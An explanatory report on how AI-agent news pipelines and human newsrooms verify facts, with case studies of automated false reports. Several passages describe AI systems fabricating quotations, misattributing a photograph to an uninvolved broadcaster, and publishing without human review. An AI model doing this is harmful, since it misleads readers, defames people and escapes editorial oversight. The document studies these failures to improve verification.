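# Verifying facts when AI agents find the sources, write the story and publish it

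## How a publishing pipeline run by agents works

An agent pipeline is a chain of AI agents, each doing one job and passing its output to the next, that ends in publication. An agent here is a language model that can run a search, open a web page or query a database, and that chooses its next step based on the results. In a news pipeline, one agent may monitor the sources while others choose the stories, write them and check the writing. People design the chain and set its rules. Whether a person reads an article before it is published depends on the site and, at some sites, on the article.

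*Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) cites a count of about 30 such outlets worldwide from Jindex.ai, a database of AI projects built by the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya. The entrepreneur Ryan Merket launched one of them, the US technology site RuntimeWire, in May 2026 and runs it alone. He explained its design that month in *How I Built RuntimeWire* (Merket, 2026). In August, Kate Knibbs reported on the site for WIRED after it had beaten the magazine to a story.

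The unit for counting a pipeline's mistakes is the claim, the smallest statement in a text that can be true or false by itself. The sentence "OpenAI staff told a conference that the company's agents had planned a hack on a message board" contains at least three claims: that the staff spoke at a conference, that agents planned a hack, and that they did so on a message board. If the staff said all this but were wrong, the article would report the speech correctly and still leave its readers with a false belief.

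### Collecting material and choosing stories

RuntimeWire collects material with a poller, a program that checks every 30 seconds which sources are due for a fetch. The sources Merket lists include RSS feeds (machine-readable lists of a site's new posts), web pages, Threads, and lists of accounts on X. WIRED also mentions court databases, company filings and web forums. When the poller finds an X post that starts a thread, it stores the author's whole thread, up to about 50 posts, because in Merket's experience a single post almost never contains the full story. Everything goes into a staging table, which holds unpublished candidates, and a simple text-matching rule makes a first guess at each one's category.

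Some of this material will be wrong before any agent reads it. An inherited error is a false statement that a pipeline copies accurately from a source. Storing the full thread helps prevent quoting a founder out of context, but it doesn't catch a founder's overstatement of a funding round. Sources also change after the poller has visited them, so a careful pipeline keeps a source snapshot, a copy of the source as it was when the agent read it. Without one, nobody can later tell whether the agent misread a page or the page's owner rewrote it.

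The next agent does the work of an assignment editor, the person in a newsroom who decides which stories to pursue. On each run it takes up to 25 candidates and drops anything older than about 48 hours. The rest go to a small, fast model (gpt-5-mini, when Merket wrote), which removes duplicates and scores what remains as story or noise. Merket says he tuned this agent more than any other.

Merket told the technology journalist Mathew Ingram that the site published 1,627 articles in its first 11 weeks, or 2.3% of 71,796 stories. Ingram's *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI* describes all 71,796 as "written". By Merket's own account, however, the agents write up only stories that the curating step has approved, so the larger figure more probably counts candidates. Either way, the low rate is evidence of selectivity but not much evidence of accuracy, because a model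 can score a false story as highly newsworthy.

Two kinds of error enter at this point, omissions and outdated information. An omission can be a whole story the reader needed or a single fact inside one. Outdated information was true when the source stated it but no longer is. A 48-hour limit only partly protects against it, because a post from this morning can repeat last year's figure.

Other sites choose stories using less evidence. gentic.news, an AI news site built by one engineer, scans 42 RSS feeds and six X accounts every six hours. According to gentic.news' *Transparency & Trust*, a keyword rule discards about 70% of the items, and a model then scores the titles of the rest, 20 at a time. The system fetches the full text only after this scoring, so a false story with a striking headline is more likely to pass the filter than a sound story with a dull one.

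### Extracting facts and drafting

RuntimeWire became known for a story from the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, where OpenAI staff gave a surprise talk about how the company's own agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Merket, who was not in the room, told Gizmodo (*An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?*) that he had seen a photo on X from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, with a QR code that led to the live captions. He captured a transcript of the captions and fed it to his agents while the talk was still going on. The agents compared it with the speakers' details, official material and existing records of the incident, then drafted, edited and fact-checked an article. The article went live about six minutes after he sent the transcript and more than three hours before WIRED's.

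After the transcript is ready and before drafting begins, an agent has to extract statements from the raw material and keep track of who made each one. Few sites describe this step. The typical error is crediting a real statement to the wrong person or source. Live captions make attribution harder because they often garble names and may run two speakers together. Merging several articles into one creates the same difficulty. gentic.news labels each source's text before drafting so that the writing model can match each fact to its source.

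While drafting, a model may make up a quotation, source, event or figure, which is usually called hallucination. A language model writes by producing likely continuations, so when the notes lack a detail that news articles normally contain, it may make up a likely one. Editorial rules can make this worse. The system at gentic.news rejects any article under 2,000 characters, and its instructions to the writing model require specific metrics and forbid speculation without evidence. A model working from a three-line announcement cannot easily meet all of these requirements.

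Distortion is harder to spot because the material has a basis in the source. The draft drops a "may", presents a sequence of events as cause and effect, or emphasizes the wrong point. RuntimeWire's software offers several tones for its articles, including "Bloomberg" and "contrarian", and a contrarian tone calls for an opposing angle whether or not the facts support one.

Two competent readers judged the Black Hat article very differently. WIRED found a typo in the subheading and thought the focus was strange, because the article dwelt on the agents rebuilding a message board when the surprising thing was that they had created one in the first place. Ingram, who has covered technology for many years, found the article clear, comprehensive and better than a lot of human work. These judgments can both be right. A claim-by-claim check will pass an article if every claim is correct, even if its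 emphasis is misleading.

### Reviewing the draft

Most pipelines put each draft through one or more gates before publication. A gate is an automatic check that can block, correct or return a text. At Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site, separate AI verifiers fact-check each article and block it if they detect a fault. Moj Kraj, a Croatian site that covers more than 124 localities, scores its drafts on factors including neutrality. Only 20 to 30 of its roughly 100 drafts a day clear the threshold, according to *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). A neutral draft can still be false, so scoring for neutrality does not replace fact-checking.

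Two numbers describe how well a gate works. The escape rate is the share of false claims that it lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. Suppose a gate examines 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. It misses 10 of the false ones and flags 95 of the 950 true ones, so its escape rate is 20% and its false alarm rate is 10%. Of the 135 flags it raises, only 40, fewer than a third, are on false claims. A publisher who tires of the 95 false alarms will be tempted to make the gate less strict, which raises the escape rate.

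Adding a second gate helps less if the two have correlated errors, meaning that both tend to make mistakes on the same items. If the 10 false claims that escaped the first checker go to a second with the same 20% escape rate, about two will remain if its mistakes are independent of the first's, but all 10 will remain if it misses the same claims. Redazione Zero has two agents gather the news independently, one on an Anthropic model and one on an OpenAI model. That should reduce the overlap in their errors, though both may still find the same mistaken article.

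Sources can also overlap. They are independent only if they did not get the information from each other or from a common origin. gentic.news gives a story a "corroboration badge" when multiple sources have covered it, but five outlets that rewrote one press release amount to a single source. The site compares other outlets' coverage before drafting, but its rules for the finished draft cover things like length, structure and attribution, and its fact-checking agent checks articles after they are published.

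A reviewer, human or machine, can work much faster with a provenance record, a log that links each published claim to the source passage, data or code it came from. RuntimeWire came close to providing one in an article about Parka, an unannounced Anthropic meeting recorder whose traces it found in the company's desktop application. Salkever's *What if agentic AI is better at the news than humans* describes how the article listed the software versions examined, the tests that failed and cryptographic hashes of the files. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, which another investigator can use to confirm that they have the identical file.

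The Dissent, a San Francisco site that the portfolio analyst Dakota Carrasco runs in his spare time, advertises "full provenance" for every story. But WIRED found that its agents tend to mention their sources without linking to them. Carrasco said he was working on it.

### Publishing

After a RuntimeWire article is approved, the software adds tags and links to the companies and people involved, then publishes it immediately or schedules it for later. According to WIRED, Merket usually reads stories before publication, but if the agents determine that a story poses few legal risks, the AI editor publishes it and he reads it afterwards.

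The rule makes sense for a one-person company, which a single libel suit could put out of business. It protects readers less well, because many errors that mislead them carry little legal risk. An incorrect date for a software release or a wrong score on a technical test will seldom prompt a legal threat, so the rule lets such errors through unread. The rule also depends on the agents' own classification of each story. If they rate a damaging story as harmless, it skips the one reader who might have caught the mistake.

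Merket described a second safeguard to Kahn, in which the system holds a story if the evidence is thin, nobody can verify the account, or a central fact has no attributable source. He also told WIRED that he contacts the companies and people in a story for comment before publication. In the Black Hat case, six minutes left hardly any time for a reply, although OpenAI's staff were giving their account in public at that moment.

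Other publishers sort stories by subject or type, which makes them less dependent on a model's judgment of each story. The Tucson Daily Brief in Arizona automatically publishes routine items aggregated from RSS feeds, but its founder, Nicholas De Leon, edits and fact-checks every draft about a town hall meeting. Redazione Zero's public charter bans crime and court reporting, medical advice and dosage information. These rules are crude, but outsiders can inspect them more easily than a risk score inside a model.

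### Redistributing

After publication, RuntimeWire's system automatically translates articles, turns some into a daily podcast and videos with artificial voices, posts to X and YouTube, and emails subscribers a recap. A qualification in the original article can get lost in any of these versions. The versions are also separate copies, so correcting the original does not by itself change, for example, a podcast episode that people have already downloaded.

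Other sites and people then pass the stories on. Ingram reports that Citybiz, a business site that consists mostly of paid press releases, ran its own AI-written version of RuntimeWire's Black Hat story. A blogger repeated another such story in *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI*, then added an apology to the post saying that its source appeared to be an entirely AI-generated newsroom and that the story did not seem to be real.

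Once an error is published, another pipeline can collect it as source material. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who runs the Computational Journalism Lab at Northwestern University, told WIRED that he and a colleague had tested tools such as ChatGPT and Claude on four topics, and that the tools brought up AI-written sources 16 percent of the time. A pipeline can also reuse its own errors. After publishing an article, the system at gentic.news extracts the companies, people and relationships in it and adds them to a database, which supplies background for later articles. A false relationship in the database can therefore reappear months later as established context.

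### Who reads the text, and when

A human checkpoint is a point where a person reads the text before publication and has the power and time to stop it. Merket himself decided that the Black Hat disclosure was newsworthy and that the public record was strong enough to publish, but that was a decision about the topic. The article Ingram read had about 1,500 words, which take roughly six minutes to read at an ordinary pace, and the agents needed part of those six minutes to write it. Unless the first version was much shorter, Merket can at most have skimmed the text before it appeared.

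Human review in these newsrooms takes four forms:

- Reading before publication. Olivier Robichaud, editor-in-chief and only human hire of Montreal's *Journal Métro*, verifies each AI draft before it runs.
- Reading after publication. RuntimeWire treats its low-risk stories this way. The reader can correct an error, but some of the audience has already seen it.
- Approval without real reading. Someone clicks a button, and the log shows human consent to a text that nobody examined.
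- No reading. Emilio Salmeri, Redazione Zero's publisher, sets the rules and accepts responsibility for what appears, but does not select, review or approve stories beforehand.

Approval without reading is the hardest of these to detect, because it leaves the same record as careful review and no publisher advertises it. Having a human editor does not guarantee that anyone reads a paper's stories before publication. Daily News, a US platform on which anyone can apply to run an automated local paper, had 45 publications in December 2026. Eleven were labelled "Automated edition: this paper has no local editor yet", and the other 34 had a human editor. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* explains that these editors can make as many or as few decisions as they like and leave the rest to the AI.

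Bylines also don't show whether a person read a story before it was published. Merket says his name is on every RuntimeWire story because he answers for all of them. He told WIRED that he once ran the site from a campsite in Big Bend National Park, with only a phone, and published more than 80 articles that week.

RuntimeWire has described itself differently to different audiences. Its ethics page, quoted by Gizmodo, said that "the pipeline starts and ends with people". Merket's email to Ingram promised "a human editor making the final call". But according to company figures reported by Salkever, about half the stories begin with something Merket spotted, and over a recent month he made the final decision to publish on roughly six in ten. At the site's early rate of some 21 articles a day, that means eight or nine a day went out without his decision. The ethics page is accurate about those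 articles only if "ends with people" includes a person reviewing them after publication.

A publisher can contradict itself on a single page about whether a person checks its articles. gentic.news says that it publishes every article "without human editing". A few lines later, its disclosure statement describes an editor who "writes, edits, or reviews individual articles before publication". Under the heading "Human Oversight", the publisher says that nobody reviews individual articles before they go out.

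## How newsrooms verify and how often they fail

To verify a story, a reporter in a conventional newsroom traces each claim to its primary source, looks for independent confirmation and asks the people concerned for a response. Someone else then checks the text line by line, and the newsroom publishes a correction if an error still gets through. Newsrooms often skip steps, and some of the worst failures happened because everyone assumed that a colleague had done the checking.

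### The procedure

A primary source is the document, data set or witness that first supplied the information. Katie Sanders, managing editor of the US fact-checking site PolitiFact, told Poynter that student journalists should read a study itself, not just an article about it. Sanders also often sees people learn one fact and exaggerate it on air, so a checker also has to make sure the sentence claims no more than the source supports.

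Independent confirmation guards against a primary source that is mistaken or lying. Der Spiegel's *Der Fall Relotius* (2019), a three-member commission's report on fabrications at the German news magazine, proposed that writers find two independent sources for every relevant statement of fact. Sometimes no second source is available. Under Poynter's *Editorial Standards and Ethics Policy* for MediaWise, its media literacy project, a fact-check that has to rely on another outlet's anonymous sources must state that MediaWise could not verify the report.

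Asking the people concerned gives them a chance to deny a claim or add what the reporter didn't know. PolitiFact's reporters also send each fact-check to the experts who helped with it, and those experts can point out mistakes.

The second reader works from a checklist of errors that writers make confidently, such as misspelled names, wrong job titles, and millions confused with billions. At MediaWise, one staff member edits the script and confirms its accuracy, another reviews it, and the project's named director decides if they cannot agree on the rating. But in a survey of 155 US newspapers, cited by the University of Oregon researcher Scott Maier in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, only half always had a copy editor read the stories they posted online. Maier also writes that error rates fall markedly when reporters recheck their work sentence by sentence and when newsrooms hold people accountable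 for mistakes. Public correction is the weakest step, since newspapers corrected fewer than 2% of the flawed stories he tracked.

### One sentence, annotated

In 2024 the non-profit publisher Outrider ran an article about climate change memes under the byline Victoria Goldiee. It quoted "Juliet Pinto, a Professor of Psychology" at Pennsylvania State University. Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at the Toronto online magazine The Local, later wrote to Pinto about it. A magazine fact-checker marks every word that could be wrong and notes the evidence beside it. For this attribution the notes would look roughly like this:

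| Words | What the checker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Juliet Pinto | Finds her on the university's own website and compares the spelling | She exists |
| a Professor | Reads her current title there | Correct |
| of Psychology | Reads her department there | Wrong: she is a professor of communications |
| at Pennsylvania State University | Confirms that she still works there | Correct |
| said | Asks the writer for notes or a recording, then asks Pinto | She had not spoken with any reporter about that research |
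| the quoted words | Compares them with the recording | No interview, so nothing to compare |

A checker can confirm who Pinto is on the university's website in a few minutes. A hurried checker would change the department from "Psychology" to "Communications" and move on, making the fabricated statement look more convincing. The most important error is that Pinto never made the statement, and it took an email to Pinto to discover that.

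### How often newspapers get things wrong

Most measurements of newspaper accuracy follow a method that Mitchell Charnley devised in 1936. Researchers clip published stories, send each one to one of its sources, and ask that source to mark the errors. The US researchers Maier and Philip Meyer ran the largest survey of this kind. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that they sent out 4,800 stories from 14 newspapers and received 3,287 replies, a response rate of 68%.

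In the table that Jonathan Stray reproduces from Maier's 2005 paper, sources alleged at least one error in 61% of the stories, with an average of 1.36 errors per story. Maier's own summary for Nieman Reports differs slightly, citing 22 newspapers and alleged errors in just over 59% of stories. As Porlezza and Russ-Mohl explain, both totals include subjective complaints, for example that a story was misleading although its facts were right. Counting only factual errors, the figure was 48%. Sources complained of misquotation in 21% of stories, a wrong headline in 15% and wrong numbers in 13%.

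These are error rates per story, whereas people who evaluate software usually measure errors per claim. If an average story contained 30 checkable claims (an assumption, since the survey did not count them), 1.36 errors per story would mean about 4.5% of claims were wrong. An agent pipeline that got only 2% of its claims wrong would still publish at least one error in 45% of its 30-claim stories, if errors occurred at random. Comparing a model's 2% with the newspapers' 61% would therefore greatly exaggerate the model's relative accuracy.

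The survey method can also overcount or undercount errors. Some alleged errors are differences of opinion, and in earlier research reporters often insisted that their stories were accurate. But sources tend to go easier on reporters they know, and a source who gave the reporter a false figure will probably not mark it as an error. People the reporter invented cannot be surveyed, so the method misses the most serious kind of fabrication.

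Researchers in Ireland avoided some of these problems in 2009 by checking 54 newspaper items themselves, and found errors in 29 (54%). Most of the errors seem to have been small, since only 3.4% of the 134 sources who answered a separate survey rated the mistakes they had found as serious or very serious. Porlezza and colleagues repeated the US survey in Switzerland in 2008, and sources reported factual errors in 60% of stories. The Italian figure was 52%, but only 15% of the sources replied, so it is weak evidence.

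Even these newer measurements are old. The US data date from 2002 and 2003, according to American Journalism Review. Since then, cuts to editors and fact-checkers should have made newsrooms less accurate, though easier searching of public records should have helped. A reasonable baseline for newspapers written by people is that about half of stories contain at least one factual error, but that figure is not a measurement of newspapers in 2026.

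Most US and Swiss sources told the researchers that errors arose because the journalist had not understood the subject, Poynter (2012) reported. Porlezza and colleagues also describe German research from 2002, which found that most of the factual errors in news agency reports were already in the press releases the agencies had used.

### Claas Relotius at *Der Spiegel*

Relotius wrote or contributed to about 60 articles for *Der Spiegel* and its website, and won around 40 journalism prizes. The magazine employed about 50 people to verify its articles, far more than any other German publication. When they rechecked his work, they found that almost all of it contained errors or was entirely made up, according to *The Relotius Scandal* by Brigitte Fehrle, who sat on the commission that investigated the case.

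The number 50 was misleading in Relotius's case. Other departments' articles went to checkers who knew the subject, but from 2001 one man, with a half-time colleague, checked everything from the department that published long reportage, wherever the story took place. The rules also required only limited checking of descriptions of places and surroundings. The checker still missed many ordinary factual errors. Relotius encouraged this by asking him for help with trivial points and telling him not to bother with others, saying he had those details from the police on the spot.

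People outside the department noticed problems. In November 2015 a reader used Google to check an article about an Englishwoman who had kept a First World War shell as a vase, and emailed the magazine a detailed list of mistakes. The email went to the editor-in-chief and almost certainly reached the department head, Matthias Geyer, but nobody answered. The article's main mistake, the claim that the shell was still live, apparently came from British newspapers. In 2017 a crew from the magazine's television arm found the boy at the center of another article and learned that his name and prison differed from those in the article. The crew accepted Relotius's explanations and investigated no further, partly because they assumed the checkers had verified the article.

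Juan Moreno, a freelancer, exposed Relotius. In November 2018 both men worked on a story about migrants and a militia on the US border with Mexico. Moreno discovered that the New York Times had given the militiaman "Chris Jaeger" a different name, Chris Maloof. He wrote to the checker, who replied that he did only the normal verification and otherwise had to believe the author. Moreno phoned Geyer on November 16 and sent him evidence two days later. Geyer forwarded the email to Relotius and asked for a written response, which gave Relotius time to invent more.

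On November 30 the magazine published a cover story on climate change with passages by Relotius from the Pacific island of Kiribati, where he had never been. The same day Moreno drove about 700 kilometers to meet Tim Foley, another militiaman in the border story, and showed him a photograph of Relotius. Foley did not know him. Maloof later told Moreno the same thing on video and held up his hands, which lacked the tattoos Relotius had described. Relotius gained a few days by showing his editors a doctored email, but he confessed on December 13.

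In a report carried by the Bangor Daily News (2018), Lucas Graves of the Reuters Institute at Oxford argued that this kind of fact-checking is not designed to catch deliberate fabrication. That is true of a check that only looks for slips, but the magazine's head checkers concluded that very careful work could have uncovered the forgeries if somebody had been skeptical. A former visiting fellow at the magazine wrote for Brookings that a phone call should have raised the alarm about the woman in Relotius's article on the US death penalty, and that the US government keeps detailed records of its Guantánamo prisoners, including the one Relotius invented a story about.

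One of the commission's remedies was a weekly spot check, for which the managing editor's office would use an app to pick a random page number. The checkers would then ask the author of that page's planned article for notes, photographs, recordings and contact details for the people in it. Another article each week would go unchecked, so that authors could never rely on someone else to find their mistakes.

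### Two freelancers in 2025

WIRED published a story by a freelancer using the name Margaux Blanchard and later concluded that AI had fabricated it. Deceiving the magazine took none of Relotius's skill. When an editor became suspicious, WIRED ran the text through two AI-detection tools, and both rated it as probably human. Staff decided otherwise after examining the details and corresponding further with the writer. WIRED admitted in a statement quoted by Press Gazette that the story had not had a proper fact-check or a final edit from a more senior editor, although stories by first-time contributors should generally get both.

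At least six publications removed Blanchard's articles. The exposure began when Jacob Furedi, editor of the newsletter Dispatch, received a pitch about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado where death investigators trained in secret. According to Joshi's *The fake journalist and AI writing our news*, the idea suited him perfectly until he looked for more details. Press Gazette then found no trace online of some experts in Blanchard's published work.

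Hune-Brown at The Local came close to being fooled as well. In September 2025 he asked freelancers for ideas about health care privatization, and Victoria Goldiee sent a promising one that already contained quotations from interviews. His colleagues agreed to assign her the story. Only then did he look more closely:

1. He searched for her name together with the Canadian publications she said she had written for, and found nothing.
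2. The magazine asked Danielle Martin, a Toronto doctor quoted in the pitch, about the interview. Martin had never heard of Goldiee.
3. He asked Goldiee for samples of her work. She sent a link to a newsletter from The Walrus, another Canadian magazine, and The Walrus confirmed that she did not write it.
4. He emailed people quoted in her published articles, including Pinto. Several replied that they had never spoken to her.
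5. He arranged a video call, which she changed to a voice call ten minutes beforehand. When he mentioned a professor who denied having spoken to her, she hung up.

The search raised a doubt, and the replies from Martin and The Walrus made it very hard to dismiss. Reading the quotations for plausibility would not have helped, because language models are good at producing plausible quotations. Elaine Sutherland, an emeritus professor of law misquoted in a Scottish legal journal, told Hune-Brown that the invented words were "the sort of thing I might say". The journal's editor said the quotations had not made him suspicious because they were what he would have expected those people to say.

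Asking the people quoted can also fail. Sally Augustin, quoted in a Goldiee article about home design, didn't remember an interview but couldn't rule one out. A first-person essay by Goldiee in The Guardian quoted nobody, so there were no sources to contact. The newspaper took the essay down pending a review.

Similar pitches were still arriving in 2026, when an editor at the Canadian news site The Tyee (2026) also asked a suspicious freelancer for a video call.

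### Which steps can an agent take over?

Agents can already do the checks that need only a search. An agent could have looked for Goldiee's Canadian articles, opened Pinto's staff page, repeated the reader's search about the shell and noticed that the New York Times had a different name for "Jaeger". It could do this for every sentence of every article, whereas the checkers at Der Spiegel sometimes had only four hours for a long one. The main danger is reading too much into a search that finds nothing. Goldiee falsely claimed that most of her Canadian work had appeared only in print, but the same claim would be true of many older writers.

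Other steps require the agent to contact people. Software can email Pinto and read her answer, but she may not reply, and a pipeline that publishes within minutes gives her little time to do so. Even Maier's survey, which sent reminders, got no answer from about a third of the sources. The pipeline therefore needs a rule for what to do when a source doesn't reply, and it should never treat silence as confirmation.

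A fact-checking agent must also get a source's contact details from somewhere other than the writer. Relotius produced an email from a supposed militiaman, so Moreno had a friend open an account whose address differed by one digit and send the newsroom an absurd confession to murder, signed with the same nickname. An agent that used the contact details Relotius supplied would have been asking him to confirm his own claims. Some claims also have to be checked by sight. To find out whether Maloof had tattoos on his hands, somebody had to meet him or at least get him on camera.

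A gate can block an article, but people write its rules, and someone has to decide whether to publish when the evidence conflicts or the rules don't cover the case. That person should be named, so that others know whom to warn and whom to blame. Geyer was the named person and had both the authority to refuse publication and two weeks' warning. He let the Kiribati passages run even though he thought Relotius might be a fraud. The magazine's two acting editors-in-chief could also have stopped the cover story, but nobody told them about Moreno's suspicions until December 17, more than two weeks after it appeared.

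## Cases in which automated publishing spread false reports

Geyer had two weeks to act on Moreno's evidence. When software passes a report from one site to the next, that time can shrink to minutes, and there may be nobody whose job is to stop it. The five cases here run from 2008 to 2025, and each has evidence for at least two stages, usually where the falsehood arose and what passed it on. The two earliest involved no language model, but this section describes them in detail because the precise times recorded by web servers and stock exchanges make it possible to trace the error almost minute by minute.

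### United Airlines, September 2008

On December 10, 2002, the Chicago Tribune correctly reported that UAL, the parent company of United Airlines, had filed for bankruptcy. A copy of the article remained for years in the online archive of the South Florida Sun-Sentinel, another newspaper owned by Tribune Co.

The Wall Street Journal's *Single Web Hit Led to UAL Glitch, Tribune Says* describes how the article resurfaced. At about 1 a.m. on Sunday, September 7, 2008, a single visit put it into a box of "most viewed" stories on the Sun-Sentinel's business page, because so few people were reading at that hour. Cohen (2008), in *Update on United Airlines story*, gives Google's timestamps for what followed, and Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, give the times from the stock market. In Eastern time, the sequence was:

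- Sunday, 1:36 a.m. Google's crawler, a program that collects web pages for the search engine, found a link that had not been there 19 minutes earlier. It fetched the article, which then became searchable on Google News.
- Monday, about 10:53 a.m. An employee of a financial information company posted a summary of the article to Bloomberg's service for professional investors. UAL's shares stood at $11.85.
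- 10:57 a.m. The price began to fall steeply, and by 11:00 it had reached $3.00.
- 11:07 a.m. The Nasdaq exchange halted trading in the stock.
- 11:16 a.m. Bloomberg carried United's denial.
- 12:30 p.m. Trading resumed at about $11.25.

The article lacked a dateline, the line at the top of a newspaper report that gives its place and date. The Sun-Sentinel's page displayed the current date above the text, and Google's software indexed the story as new. The reporter who posted it to Bloomberg made the same mistake. The reporter worked for Income Securities Advisors, a Florida newsletter about troubled companies, and routinely searched the web for "bankruptcy 2008". In the Los Angeles Times' *Old Web news causes crash in UAL shares* (2008), the newsletter's publisher, Richard Lehmann, explained that the reporter trusted the date on the page and noticed an item there about Hurricane Ike, which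 was then in the news.

So a person did consider whether the story was new, but judged by the page around the article. The article gave United's share price as 97 cents, when the stock was then trading at about $12. The readers' comments below it were from 2002, according to a Tribune press release, *Tribune Findings on United Airlines Story From December 2002*, which BoredwLife (2008) copied to a pilots' forum.

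Tribune also said that Google had crawled the same article at the same address many times before, most recently the previous week, but Google's timestamps showed that Google News first reached it that Sunday. These statements could both be true if the earlier visits were for Google's general search engine. In that case, Google already had a saved copy that would have shown the story was old, but Google News didn't check it.

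At its lowest price, UAL had lost about $1.2 billion in market value, and five large airlines together had lost about $3.5 billion. Nasdaq refused to cancel the trades, so people who had sold at $3 were stuck with their losses. UAL's share price also recovered slowly after the report was corrected. Carvalho and colleagues used the stock market as a whole, an index of airline shares and the price of oil to estimate what the price would have been without the false report. The stock was still well below that estimate after three trading sessions and returned to the expected level only on the seventh day. The economists tested several explanations for the delay and found no evidence for any.

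United discovered the error when it saw the Bloomberg headline as its shares were collapsing. Its denial appeared quickly, 23 minutes after the newsletter's posting, but anyone who sold at the bottom needed it within seven minutes. A rule that an event's date must come from the article or an official record, never from the surrounding page, could have stopped the error earlier. The crawler would have indexed the story as undated, and the reporter would have had to look for a court filing or call United.

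### The Los Angeles Times earthquake report, June 2017

In 2017, researchers at the California Institute of Technology were correcting the recorded location of a magnitude 6.8 earthquake that struck Santa Barbara on June 29, 1925. Their revision accidentally triggered an email alert from the US Geological Survey (USGS), the government agency that reports earthquakes. The subject line misdated the earthquake to June 29, 2025.

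The USGS sent the alert at 4:49 p.m. Pacific time on June 21, 2017, according to the agency's statement in KEYT's *USGS software glitch leads to 6.8M earthquake alerts for Santa Barbara* (2017). At 4:52 p.m. the Los Angeles Times automatically published a tweet and a website story written by Quakebot, a program that turns USGS alerts into short articles.

Anchorage Daily News' *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday* (2017) describes how people discovered that the report was false. Reporters looked for information, and people wondered why nobody was tweeting about an earthquake that millions should have felt. "Obviously no one felt it," a USGS spokesman said, "because it didn't happen." The Los Angeles Times retracted its story after 20 minutes. The USGS sent a corrected email about an hour after the first one, so a program relying only on those emails would have left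 the story up for most of that hour. The harm seems to have been limited to some alarm and embarrassment.

Quakebot needed only a rule to reject any earthquake not dated within, say, the past hour. Such a rule takes almost no work and delays a real report by only a fraction of a second, which matters because an earthquake program is meant to publish quickly. Human review would have been much slower, and an editor skimming the alert could easily have read 2025 as a typing error.

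Another possible check was to look for the earthquake on the agency's website. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* reports that the earthquake never appeared there, and that the emails carry a warning that no seismologist has reviewed them. The website and the emails are not independent sources, but the fault affected only the emails. Comparing two channels from one source can therefore catch a transmission error, but not a mistake in the measurement itself.

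Canceling a false alert quickly may not help once other programs have copied it. In August 2016 Japan's meteorological agency falsely reported a magnitude 9.1 earthquake near Tokyo and canceled the report within seconds. At least one smartphone app had already passed it on, frightening people and disrupting some train services.

### BNN Breaking and the wrong broadcaster

United's bankruptcy and the Santa Barbara earthquake were real events reported with the wrong dates. At BNN Breaking, a news site based in Hong Kong, software added a falsehood that was not in the original article.

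The New York Times' *It Looked Like a Reliable News Site* (2024) reconstructs the BNN case largely from former employees' accounts. Another news site had reported that a prominent Irish broadcaster was facing trial over alleged sexual misconduct, but did not name him because a court order forbade the media to do so. BNN used an AI chatbot to paraphrase the article and published the result with a photograph of Dave Fanning, an Irish DJ and talk-show host who had nothing to do with the trial. The newspaper presumes that the software matched the phrase "prominent Irish broadcaster" with a picture of one.

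MSN, Microsoft's news portal, had a license to republish BNN's articles and promoted this one. For hours the story was on the default home page of everyone in Ireland who used Microsoft's Edge browser. Many people contacted Fanning about it. His lawyers wrote to BNN and got no reply, but the story disappeared from both sites a day after it ran. In January 2024 he sued BNN and Microsoft for defamation, and BNN responded with an article accusing him of "desperate tactics".

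A check that covers only text could have approved this story, because every sentence might have been a faithful paraphrase and the false claim might have come entirely from the photograph. The software lacked a rule that an article may show a recognizable person only if the source names that person in connection with the event. Here the source named nobody, so the software should have used no portrait. Even a correct guess would have been a serious mistake, since it would have identified a man whom the court had protected.

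At first, BNN employees put other outlets' articles into the AI tool and then "validated" the rewritten versions by looking for errors. Stories that nobody had validated appeared under a generic byline such as "BNN Newsroom". Then the tool's output grew to hundreds and sometimes thousands of stories a day, far more than the staff could read. BNN's founder, Gurbaksh Chahal, told a journalist, Hemin Bakir, to concentrate on stories that had a significant number of readers, such as those on MSN, which meant checking stories after they were published.

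Chahal also insisted on putting employees' names on stories that no employee had read, and the software assigned the names at random. Kasturi Chakraborty, whose name appeared on the Fanning story, received an email saying she should be "utterly ashamed". After the change, readers and other sites' software no longer had any way to tell which stories had been checked. When Bakir objected, Chahal fired him.

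Some of BNN's corrections made its errors harder to trace. After a lawyer complained that a story contained invented quotations from him, BNN removed him from the story and backdated it to before the opinion column he believed was its source. Any pipeline that later collected the page would have received the false date and could have listed BNN's story as the earlier one.

Microsoft ended its agreement with BNN, which stopped publishing in April 2024. Within about a week the same operation reopened as TrimFeed, so a list of banned sites would already have been out of date. TrimFeed closed when Chahal learned that The New York Times was about to publish its report.

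### An invented quotation in *The Economic Times*, July 2025

In another case involving MSN, a false report spread from a newspaper to the aggregator and then into chatbots' answers. In July 2025, Donald Trump posted an AI-generated video of Barack Obama being arrested. The Global Desk of *The Economic Times*, an Indian business newspaper, published a story about the video. The story quoted Nina Jankowicz, a US disinformation researcher, calling it "political disinformation at its worst", but she had never spoken to the newspaper.

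In *Why this Indian newsroom AI story scandal should terrify readers*, Dawes (2025) traces the fabricated quotation from the newspaper to MSN and then to AI tools, which soon confirmed it as real. Jankowicz, who monitors mentions of her name because trolls target her, pointed out the fabrication on Bluesky a day after publication. The newspaper later deleted the quotation from the article without a correction or an apology.

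Dawes, a former editor at the rival Hindustan Times, concludes that a language model almost certainly made up the quotation. His evidence is circumstantial: the prose did not sound like Indian journalism, and the byline named no reporter although the story appeared to include an interview. The article would have spread the same way whoever invented the quotation. What's New in Publishing's *The Risk of AI* explains that search engines indexed the article, aggregators copied it, and AI tools stored it in the systems they retrieve information from.

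This sequence could have misled an agent that checks facts by searching the web. If the agent had searched for the quotation that week, it could have found the same words at a major newspaper and on MSN, and counted one source as two. Another chatbot might have supplied a third apparent confirmation. The newspaper could have prevented this by refusing to publish a quotation described as coming from an interview unless someone had a recording, notes or an email from the person quoted. It was better placed to ask for that evidence than any later site in the chain.

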